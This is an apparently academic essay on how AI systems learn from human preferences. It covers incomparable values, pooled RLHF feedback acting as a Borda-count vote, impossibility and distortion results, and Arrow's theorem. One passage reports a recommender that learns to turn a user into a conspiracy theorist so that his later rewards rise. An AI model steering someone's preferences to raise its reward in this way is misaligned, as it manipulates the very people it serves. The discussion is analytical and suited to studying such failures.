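A gambler who reverses his preference may be confused by the arithmetic, but the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options can lack a ranking even when the chooser knows everything that matters. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) explains her argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, judged only on taste. Suppose a diner has tried both and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, any improvement to the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the diner may find that adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. In that case, the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty, even though neither was tastier than the other.

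Chang calls this fourth relation parity and says that the two desserts are on a par. One number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another. So if parity exists, a single utility function, which gives each option one number, cannot represent the diner's tastes correctly.

Chang chose the dessert example to block the objection that the diner just doesn't know which dessert she likes better. Once she has tasted both, there seems to be no fact about what tastes good to her that she could still be missing. It is harder to answer the doubt that she may find two slices of pie easy to compare but pie and sorbet hard to compare, and so miss a real but small difference. The argument depends on her report that the cream didn't settle the matter, and she would report the same thing if she had missed such a difference. Chang's case seems stronger where the considerations differ more in kind,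 as when someone must choose between a country with political freedom but a likely life of poverty and a country with comfort but no freedom.

Chang holds that when two options are on a par and a person's reasons don't settle the choice, she can commit to one, and that this commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before. Someone torn between two careers, for example, may commit to nursing and then have a reason to prefer it. An observer who arrives later will find a firm preference and may wrongly assume she always had it.

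Goodman argues that some rival conceptions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it. That may be true of someone who is torn between lending the thousand laptops by need and lending them by merit. But we can't infer parity from the public dispute, because each side may have a definite preference and think the other wrong.

### Values that change with the choice

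Some choices change the person who makes them. The philosopher L. A. Paul discussed such cases in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, where her best-known example is having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. She may value her free evenings highly now and hardly miss them in two years. She has a settled preference at each time, but she lacks a ranking of the two lives that both versions of her must accept.

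A machine that learns preferences can also alter them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this as a decision problem in which a person's reward function can change from one step to the next, partly because of the machine's actions. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob, or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them, so the first one has a reward of −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom each further one has a reward of 100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's rewards as he feels them at each step, its best plan over any run of more than two steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

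Judging every step by Bob's starting preferences would prevent the conversion. But if Bob started out as a conspiracy theorist, the best plan by that standard would be to keep him one. Most people would say that the unconverted Bob's preferences should count, but the numbers alone don't justify that choice. The same numbers could describe a reluctant child who would come to love piano lessons, and many parents would arrange those lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right standard from the formal structure of a problem.

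Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either encouraged unwelcome influence or was so cautious that it left the machine unable to act in many settings. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another through such changes without a general theory of how to do it.

### A preference with gaps

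An unsettled preference can still have a definite structure, and mathematicians can describe it with a set of utility functions instead of one. The person prefers A to B only if every function agrees:

A ≻ B if and only if *u*(A) > *u*(B) for every *u* in the set *U*

Suppose that Helen judges a school closure by the lessons it preserves and the protection it gives, each on a scale of points. She thinks that lessons deserve somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, and she has no view within that range. Her set then contains one function for each weight *w* from 0.4 to 0.6:

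*u*(closure) = *w* × lessons + (1 − *w*) × protection

| Option | Lessons | Protection | Score at *w* = 0.4 | Score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two-week closure | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| A+: two weeks with a little tutoring | 8.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| A++: two weeks with a lot of tutoring | 11 | 3 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| B: eight-week closure | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Helen prefers A+ to A, because it ranks higher at every weight. She prefers neither A nor A+ to B, because which option ranks higher depends on the weight. The diner regarded the pie, the cream and the sorbet in the same way. She does prefer A++ to B, because it adds enough tutoring to rank higher at every weight. The short closure ranks higher at every weight only if the improvement to lessons exceeds 2.5 points.

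The same set of weights could describe a hidden preference, in which case one weight would be right and more evidence about Helen would narrow the range. If her preference is indeterminate, the range already describes it fully. A system that averages over the weights treats both cases the same way. At the average weight of 0.5, A and B both score 5.5 and A+ scores 5.75, so its output represents Helen as having been indifferent and now preferring the short closure with a little tutoring, although she holds neither view.

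*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that economists have found gaps in people's preferences in experiments. It proposes replacing the single reward number with a list of numbers, one for each kind of value. Most training data would not reveal the gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally make people pick one of two answers and don't let them say the two are incomparable. In one mechanism the paper considers, a person who must answer anyway picks at random how much weight to give each kind of value, then chooses accordingly. Helen would then pick A on some days and B on others, and her choices would look like noise even though her standards were consistent.

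### What an even split can mean

Suppose that a hundred people each choose once between A and B, and fifty choose A. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the two closures equal scores. But the hundred may all be indifferent, they may all have gaps like Helen's, or they may form two camps of fifty with firm, opposite preferences. If they are all indifferent, nobody would complain about either choice, but if they form two camps, either choice defeats half the citizens on something they care about.

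A second round of questions can distinguish the three. The same people now choose between B and A+, which is A slightly improved by adding the tutoring. The table shows the expected results if those with no preference choose at random.

| Behind the first 50/50 split | Split between A+ and B | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | Nearly 100 to 0 | About 50, all from B to A+ |
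| Nobody can rank A and B | About 50 to 50 | About 50, half in each direction |
| Two firm camps | About 50 to 50 | Almost nobody |

The improvement separates indifference from the other two cases because it sways only people who found the closures exactly equal. Asking the same people again separates the gaps from the camps because it shows who changed their answer. A fresh sample of a hundred would split evenly in both kinds of society, without showing who had changed.

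The test is harder to interpret with real people. The improvement has to be large enough for them to notice but too small to close a gap or win over an opponent, and an experimenter can only guess at the right size. People who can't rank the options may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, or because they have committed themselves in Chang's sense, and they will then look like people with a settled preference. A longer delay between the rounds would make people less likely to repeat an answer just to seem consistent. So would letting them reply "I can't compare these", although some people would use that reply to avoid thinking.

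People's reports of how strongly they prefer something are less reliable than they seem. In the first gambling experiment, the students split almost evenly between the safer and riskier bets and reported fairly strong preferences, but when they chose the safer bet, they usually put a higher price on the riskier one.

A more sophisticated model can't get the answer out of pooled single choices either. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer strength of preference from comparisons alone. Its method multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a sensitivity that varies from one judgement to the next, and learns how that sensitivity is distributed. In the paper's tests, this raised a small language model's overall result by 11.2 points over the usual method, and it did more for underrepresented groups. But the sensitivity is always positive, so it can change the size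 of a gap in scores but not its direction. When the pooled answers to a question split evenly, the only gap that fits is zero, whichever kind of society gave the answers.

### Looking for the preference behind the bias

Many behavioural economists, who study how people depart from textbook rationality, are more hopeful about recovering a definite preference. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticises their approach, which treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what she would have chosen without them, and takes that as the measure of her welfare. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, the approach's most influential advocates, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

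Infante and colleagues test this standard against an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then said what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups could go home with exactly the same things, but the standard doesn't settle which figure is mistaken. A student who pays full attention, knows all about the mug and can calculate without limit still has to put some value on it, and nothing on Sunstein and Thaler's list determines what that value should be.

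The deeper objection is that the method assumes each person has an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of bad psychology. Behavioural economists have described that psychology in detail, but they assume the inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks. Sunstein and Thaler discuss a cafeteria whose customers take whatever food is most prominent, and infer that these customers have no well-formed preferences. In a later book, they want planners to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues ask how a planner is supposed to reconstruct those judgements.

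They accept that purification works in some cases. Energy companies sell identical gas on complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest one. Hardly anyone doubts that those customers would rather pay less, so it is reasonable to call their choice a mistake. Price is a standard that doesn't depend on the customer's judgement. There is no comparable standard for the mug or for Helen's choice between lessons and protection.

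Thoma (2020), discussing a later book by Sugden, called the critique powerful. Defenders of purification mostly reply that it needs no inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had endorsed it as a way to measure welfare, while doubting that governments should steer people's choices, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, acknowledged that he did not fully share the behavioural economists' position. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a fuller defence based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. On this account, purifying preferences means making them coherent. This answers the psychological objection but doesn't settle what the mug is worth, because a student could be coherent at $3.12 or at $7.12.

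### Preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether machines should aim at satisfying preferences at all. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, cites their observation that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption gets the order wrong. A person first judges her options by several standards, such as whether an act is honest or kind. She weighs those judgements against one another as far as she can, and only then forms a preference. The preference shows which option she favoured but not why, so a machine that has learned only preferences has little information to use when Helen faces a kind of option she has never ranked. Asking for her reasons as well would supply some of the missing information.

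Preferences can also be a poor guide to a person's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their wants to what they can get. A girl whose village has never sent girls to school may not want to go, and a machine that satisfied her preference would help keep her at home.

They propose that a machine should meet the standards that suit its role. When a choice is hard, for example, a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is best, and it helps the person make an informed decision. They add that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Evaluators usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would personally like to receive, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard.

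One reply is that unsettled preferences can still guide choice. Helen's gaps don't stop her from rejecting A when A+ is available. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that gaps nonetheless expose people to exploitation. Suppose that Helen has A+ and someone offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A for B, and she may accept again. If she does, she has lost the tutoring and gained nothing. Elliott Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule she refuses the second exchange, and she doesn't need to rank A against B to follow it.

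Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use Thornley's answer to show that a rational agent needn't maximise a single utility function. It also means that a machine could aim at Helen's preferences as they are, gaps included, so the gaps are only an argument against reducing her preferences to a single reward number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that even a single number is enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Their points about adapted and changing preferences are harder to answer, because a complete and exact record of a person's preferences could still leave open which ones the machine should serve.

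Making the machine uncertain about what a person wants helps less here than it did with Ruth's cigarettes, because asking helps only if the person has an answer. If Helen has no settled preference, how the machine words the question may decide what she says.

The ideal of a good assistant helps a government less than it helps Helen. An assistant can explain what each closure would mean and let her decide, but a government has to open or close the schools for everyone. People also disagree about what a good government would do at least as much as they disagree about the closures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, so people with gaps in their preferences would have to reach an agreement with people whose preferences have no gaps.

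## How training on pooled feedback combines conflicting views

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons pool the answers, usually without keeping track of who gave which, and fit one score to each option. If the evaluators disagree about what is good, the fitting procedure reconciles their views by a definite rule rather than through negotiation, though the developers may never have thought of themselves as choosing that rule.

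### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against an alternative drawn at random. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century.

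The proof depends on what the fitting does to each score. If the formula predicts fewer wins for option A than it actually had, raising A's score improves the fit. If it predicts too many, lowering the score does. At the best fit, the two totals match for every option:

Σ e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*c*) = Σ *w*(A, C)

Here *a* and *c* are the fitted scores of A and C, *w*(A, C) is the share of people who chose A over C, and both sums run over all the options, with A against itself counting as a tie. The left side rises whenever *a* rises, so an option that won more often must have a higher score.

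*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. These earlier writers assumed that the data reflected one set of true scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects an answer but doesn't appear in the training data, such as the evaluator's identity, mood or instructions.

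The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair and a score for each option that can be adjusted independently. A real reward model is a neural network that has to score answers nobody has judged, so it follows the rule only roughly. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, however, the learned scores closely matched the Borda counts.

Their example of this harm is a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users are well off and lose one point each when information about the grant takes up space, while the other 20 gain ten points each. Mentioning the grant then benefits users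 by 1.2 points on average. But if every user picks the option that is better for them, 80 per cent of the comparisons favour the alternative, and the grant's fitted score is about 1.4 lower. The comparisons would be the same if the poorer students gained a thousand points each.

With two options, Borda count is the same as majority rule. With more, each person in effect gives an option the same credit for every alternative she ranks below it, no matter how strongly she prefers it. Ignoring the strength of preferences is bad for the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

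They also found that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if, roughly, people's disagreement is spread in the same way around every option. This may be a fair assumption when evaluators are all trying to pick the clearer of two explanations and sometimes make mistakes, but it is a poor one for a contested goal, where some options divide people far more than others.

### A compromise with little support

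*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can happen without that condition. It describes three equally large groups that disagree about how long summaries should be. Two strongly want opposite extremes, and the third slightly prefers a middle length.

| Value to each group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
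| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average and medium ones come last, but the learned ranking puts medium first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the group that wants long summaries picks medium over long only 4.7 per cent of the time, while the other two groups each do so 73.1 per cent of the time. The average across the three groups is 50.3 per cent, so medium narrowly beats long. Medium beats short by the same margin, and short and long split evenly.

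Medium wins because the formula gives strong preferences less than proportional weight. Tripling an option's one-point lead raises a person's chance of picking it only from 73 to 95 per cent. The group that wants long summaries therefore has far less than three times the influence of either other group, even though it has three times as much at stake in this comparison.

Medium's fitted score is only 0.013 points above the others, and it would take roughly 100,000 comparisons to distinguish a true win rate of 50.3 per cent from an even split with ordinary statistical confidence. If everyone valued medium at 0.9 instead of 1, it would win only 48.8 per cent of the time and come last, as it already does when the options are ranked by average value. If medium stayed at 1 and each extreme group valued its favourite at 40 instead of 4, medium's win rate would fall to 48.7 per cent, a change of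 less than two percentage points for a tenfold increase in value.

Halpern and colleagues note that, later in training, optimising hard against a reward model can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in what the language model writes. They add that many developers take the majority answer for each pair before fitting a model. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. With enough evaluators per pair, the training data would then record medium's 50.3 per cent as an outright win.

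One could defend the medium summary as a reasonable compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as rewarding "breadth of acceptability", which a committee that has to issue one summary might well want. Critics usually complain that Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones. Somebody should decide whether to seek a compromise, but the developers pooled the comparisons without asking whether anyone wanted one.

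### What the alternatives do to the result

Borda count depends on which alternatives people see, so whoever assembles the comparisons has some power over the ranking. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups of equal size judge three options.

| | Group A | Group B | Average value | Win rate against option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 57.5% |
| Option 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 52.0% |
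| Option 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |

Option 2 has the highest average and beats option 1 head to head, by 50.2 per cent to 49.8. But option 1 does better than option 2 against option 3. The learned ranking puts option 2 first if option 3 makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives people see, but option 1 first if it makes up 4 per cent. The top option changes even though people's preferences stay the same and option 3 isn't a serious contender in either case.

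Shirali and colleagues stress that this effect persists even with infinitely many comparisons covering every pair, because the share of each alternative is part of the quantity that the method estimates.

For language models, those shares can be nearly accidental. Developers usually get the candidate answers by sampling from a model, which may produce twenty slightly different wordings of one answer and only one of another. Halpern and colleagues call such near-duplicates approximate clones, and point out that adding them can change the learned scores of unrelated answers. A few extra paraphrases of option 3 would raise its share from 2 per cent to 4.

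Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in real opinions, using US surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. The researchers split the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party, and used each group's answers to estimate how much it valued each reply. Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. Averaging the estimated values put "not at all likely" first, which was the Republicans' first choice and the unaligned group's second. Moving 20 per cent of the sampling from some replies to others was enough to change the Borda winner.

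This example illustrates the mathematics better than it measures a real harm. Nobody was voting on a policy about electric cars. The researchers chose the question as an illustration and calculated the pairwise comparisons from a model of the groups. Their wider check of 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys is more informative. Changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136, so most of the rankings were stable. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling was enough.

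### Why anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues proved in 2025 that no method can learn the ranking of options by average value from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two options and two types of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown this for people who always choose the option they value more. The 2025 proof covers any model in which choice probabilities vary smoothly with value, including Bradley-Terry.

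A second population, in which everyone values medium summaries 0.013 points above short and long ones, would produce exactly the same win rates as the three disagreeing groups. By the Bradley-Terry formula, medium would beat each of the others 50.3 per cent of the time, and short and long would split evenly. Yet medium has the highest average value in the uniform population and the lowest in the divided one. A method given only unlinked answers gets the same data from both populations, so it must give both the same ranking and be wrong about one.

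The reward model can therefore fit the divided population perfectly. Every predicted win rate would match the data, so a developer who checked the fit would find no sign of a problem.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower average value. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of the best achievable average. The value a person places on an option runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how reliably people choose the option they value more. With β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons.

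If each person makes one comparison and the number of options is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β^) / (1 − e^−β^)

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method may deliver only 40 per cent of the achievable average. The proof uses a population similar to the chatbot's customers. A fifth of the people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At β = 5, every comparison splits almost exactly evenly, so the data don't distinguish the special option from the others, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. Asking each person several questions could help in principle, but the same limit applies to any method that chooses an option that loses every head-to-head vote no more often than a random draw would.

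The limit is milder when people choose less reliably, and is only 1.08 at β = 1. A person who wavers between two options shows that she cares little about the difference, so her mistakes help show how strongly she feels, which perfectly consistent choices would hide.

Borda count does worse than the limit. Gölz and colleagues could guarantee only that its distortion stays below the square of the figure above, and that square is about 6.4 for β = 5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It drops the single score and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average.

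RLHF can do much worse still when developers keep the language model close to the original, as they usually do. Suppose that almost all comparisons are between a popular answer C and either A or B, but the original model hardly ever produces C, so the trained model has to choose between A and B. Most people value C at 1, A a little and B at nothing, while a tiny minority values only B. A and B both lose to C nearly every time, but B's few supporters can push its win rate slightly above A's, and the reward model then ranks B above A. With β = 10 and A worth 0.1 to the majority, two supporters in every 10,000 people are enough, even though B's average value is about a five-hundredth of A's.

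These are worst cases, and the one for RLHF requires the compared answers to be very different from those the original model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two sets of answers match. Their results show that the feedback does not guarantee in general that chatbots will avoid serving people this badly, but they don't show that present chatbots do.

### Reasons to give a false answer

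All of this assumes that people answer honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives people a reason to answer dishonestly, a weakness long known from elections.

Suppose five evaluators compare a two-week school closure, an eight-week closure and a year-long one. Three rank the options in that order. The other two prefer eight weeks, then two weeks, then a year. If everyone answers honestly, the two-week closure wins eight of its ten comparisons and the eight-week closure wins seven. If the two who prefer eight weeks falsely claim to prefer a year to two weeks, the two-week closure drops to six wins and the eight-week closure comes first with seven.

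*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) and other recent work treat every method of learning from preferences as a collective decision rule. Such rules encourage people to misreport their preferences to influence the result. Someone paid to judge chatbot answers may have little interest in doing this, but a campaigner who knows that the comparisons will help set policy has a great deal.

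*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes using the median of what different people's feedback implies, because one extreme report can shift an average much further than a median. It also shows that resisting manipulation means giving up some of the value the system could otherwise deliver.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two rules that remove the incentive to lie. One picks a person at random and follows her preferences, so a false report could only hurt her. The other holds a separate vote on each decision and counts only which side people take, so exaggerating has no effect. Both ignore how strongly people feel about one another's gains and losses. In the earlier example of a hundred citizens, closing the schools brings the larger total gain, but the random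 draw would close them only 40 per cent of the time and the vote would never close them.

### Keeping track of who disagrees

Switching to another way of fitting the data still means choosing a voting rule. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also ranks answers by Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it has no theory of whose preferences count either. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show that developers can at least choose a different rule deliberately, by designing the quantity that training minimises to implement it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* emphasises that none of these rules is neutral. Applying a new rule to the same anonymous answers also can't recover the average.

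Developers can get around the impossibility result by recording something about who answered. Shirali and colleagues show that it helps just to know that two answers came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. If one person compares medium and long summaries twice, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that she picks medium both times is 36 per cent in the divided population and 25 per cent in the uniform one. The researchers use this difference to estimate how much people disagree and to correct the training approximately.

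With more information, the method can be exact. Suppose that one member of each group compares long with medium, and developers keep the result only if all three agree. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, all three choose long about 69 times in 1,000 and medium about 25 times. Long therefore wins 73 per cent of the unanimous cases, which correctly reflects its higher average, but developers discard the other 906 results. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of people, any direct method of this kind that is guaranteed to find the best policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

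Researchers tested the idea by training a language model on feedback from three simulated types of user, who preferred different lengths of text. Keeping only unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. Developers who don't want to discard data can instead train a reward model for each type of user and average the scores, but they then have to pay to train and store all of the models.

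Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement without knowing who made each judgement. Their reward model gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single number, and a wide spread suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the judgements. They tested it on comparisons in which some evaluators had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless. Differences between the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the researchers mixed the two without labels.

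A developer can also use the spread to make a system cautious, by judging each answer by the low end of its distribution. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. One of the cautious versions cut this to 13 per cent, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Such caution is less attractive when the disputed option is the valuable one. A college chatbot that avoids answers that divide its users could hide the grant again.

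The impossibility result also applies to methods that produce distributions of scores. The divided and uniform populations produce identical anonymous data about summaries, so the method must give them identical distributions. In a talk about the work, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described the method's main use as detection. A wide spread of scores is a sign that developers should look at their data more carefully and perhaps record more of what they left out.

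### Serving groups and individuals separately

If the system has some information about its users, it can also give different people different answers. In the simplest case, there are two answers and two equally common types of user, and each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy for everyone has an average value of one half, while giving each type its preferred answer has an average value of 1.

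In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use this example to motivate a method for groups that overlap, such as older people and people who work from home. They prove that a single system can meet Gölz and colleagues' limit for every group at once, with one comparison per person. A group's distortion can approach 1 if its members share a favourite, but the limit stays the same if membership reveals nothing about what people want.

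A test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Under the method, the group that fared worst had an average distortion of 1.08 (lower is better), compared with 1.28 under Nash learning for the whole population. Serving coffees at random also did better than Nash learning, with a score of 1.12. Learning from the pooled comparisons raised the overall average but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have.

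Brodkey and colleagues had to choose their groups in advance, and the choice matters because training still pools feedback from people in the same group who disagree. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) tries to avoid this by learning a set of reward functions that suit different groups, without labels for who belongs to which group.

Another approach is to describe a group to a language model and ask what its members would prefer, but this has worked poorly so far. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on questions drawn from 6,919 Reddit communities. With about four options per question, the best model picked the community's favourite 40 per cent of the time. Accuracy was lower for small communities, which pooling is most likely to overlook. None of the models was newer than 2025, so current ones may do better.

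Personalised methods learn a reward model for each user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues infer a hidden variable that describes the user and feed it into a shared reward model. This predicted diverse users' preferences more accurately than the usual approach. Lin and Wei object that data about any one person are sparse and that tailoring models to individuals is expensive.

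Personalisation also assumes that each person has a stable preference to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that evaluators' inconsistencies lean systematically in particular directions. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent evaluators, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A personalised model could reproduce a person's inconsistencies as if they were her preferences.

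### Decisions that bind everyone

Personalisation nearly solves the problem for the summaries and the college chatbot. People who like long summaries can have them, and students who need the grant can hear about it, without anyone having to give anything up. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may still be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

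A school closure can't be tailored to each person, because the nurse and her neighbour with weak lungs have to live with the same decision. The whole gain in the two-type example came from giving people different things, so when everyone must get the same thing, the average goes back to one half, however well the system knows each person.

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that, for any algorithm whose decisions affect more than one person, collecting each person's preferences separately doesn't settle how to combine them. Two of the cases they study are allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, where whatever goes to one recipient can't go to another. Separate records still help a planner estimate how each policy would affect each person and limit how much any individual or group may lose. The researchers' method can then find the best policy within those limits.

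The planner has to supply the limits and a weight for each person's welfare. Shirali and colleagues likewise say that how to combine people's values is a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They also think nobody should treat a trained policy as a statement of what a population collectively wants, even when the averaging is appropriate and the estimates are sound.

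## Learning how to weigh one person against another

An election combines people's conflicting preferences using only their rankings of the options, without judging whose gain matters more. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of this kind can meet five modest-looking conditions at once. Economists found a way around this result, but it requires comparing one person's welfare with another's. Machine learning researchers have since studied whether a system could learn how officials make that comparison from their past decisions.

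### Why rankings are not enough

Suppose three councillors have to decide how to lend the thousand laptops. The first prefers lending by need, then merit, then a lottery. The second prefers merit, then a lottery, then need. The third prefers a lottery, then need, then merit. Two of the three prefer need to merit, two prefer merit to a lottery, and two prefer a lottery to need. Every option therefore loses to another in a majority vote, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

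Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. A procedure, in his sense, turns everyone's rankings of the options, with ties allowed, into a ranking for the society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings |
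| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the society ranks it higher |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences the society's ranking always follows |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two |

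By Arrow's theorem, no procedure satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second. Borda count, the rule that pooled reward models implicitly use, always produces a ranking but fails the fifth.

The first condition matters when developers retrain a system every year as opinions shift, because they need to know how their procedure behaves across different sets of opinions. The condition may still seem too demanding, since a learning system only has to deal with the preferences people actually have. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes changed there would be a new world and a new ranking, which need not match the old one in any particular way. His objection is fair for a ranking drawn up only once.

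Relaxing the first condition helps with some questions. Suppose only the length of a school closure matters, and each person has an ideal length and likes a closure less the further it is from that ideal. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people always yields a ranking, with the median ideal length at the top.

Voting works much less well when people are dividing something up. Suppose three neighbours vote on how to share 100 pounds, and each wants as much as possible. Two of them would vote to replace a split of 50, 30 and 20 with one of 20, 50 and 30. Two would then vote to replace that with 30, 20 and 50, and two would vote to replace that with the first split. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, warns that majority rule tends to be thoroughly inconsistent in cases like this, and he doubts that voting is the right model for judging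 social welfare. People who don't vote aren't counted, and votes contain no direct information about who is badly off.

### What comparing people adds

Arrow's procedures use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Most economists of the time agreed. Lionel Robbins had written in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Sen's Nobel lecture explains what happens when economists drop the restriction to rankings.

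Even if we can measure how strongly each person feels, we still need a way to compare one person's welfare with another's. Suppose a policy affects two people, Mia and Omar, and (3, 0) stands for an outcome where Mia's welfare is 3 and Omar's is 0. This outcome has a larger total than (1, 1). But if Omar's scale has no connection with Mia's, we can multiply all his numbers by five without losing any information about him. Then (1, 1) becomes (1, 5), which has a larger total than (3, 0). A rule that must give the same ranking however we stretch each person's scale therefore can't use the totals, and Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds for such rules.

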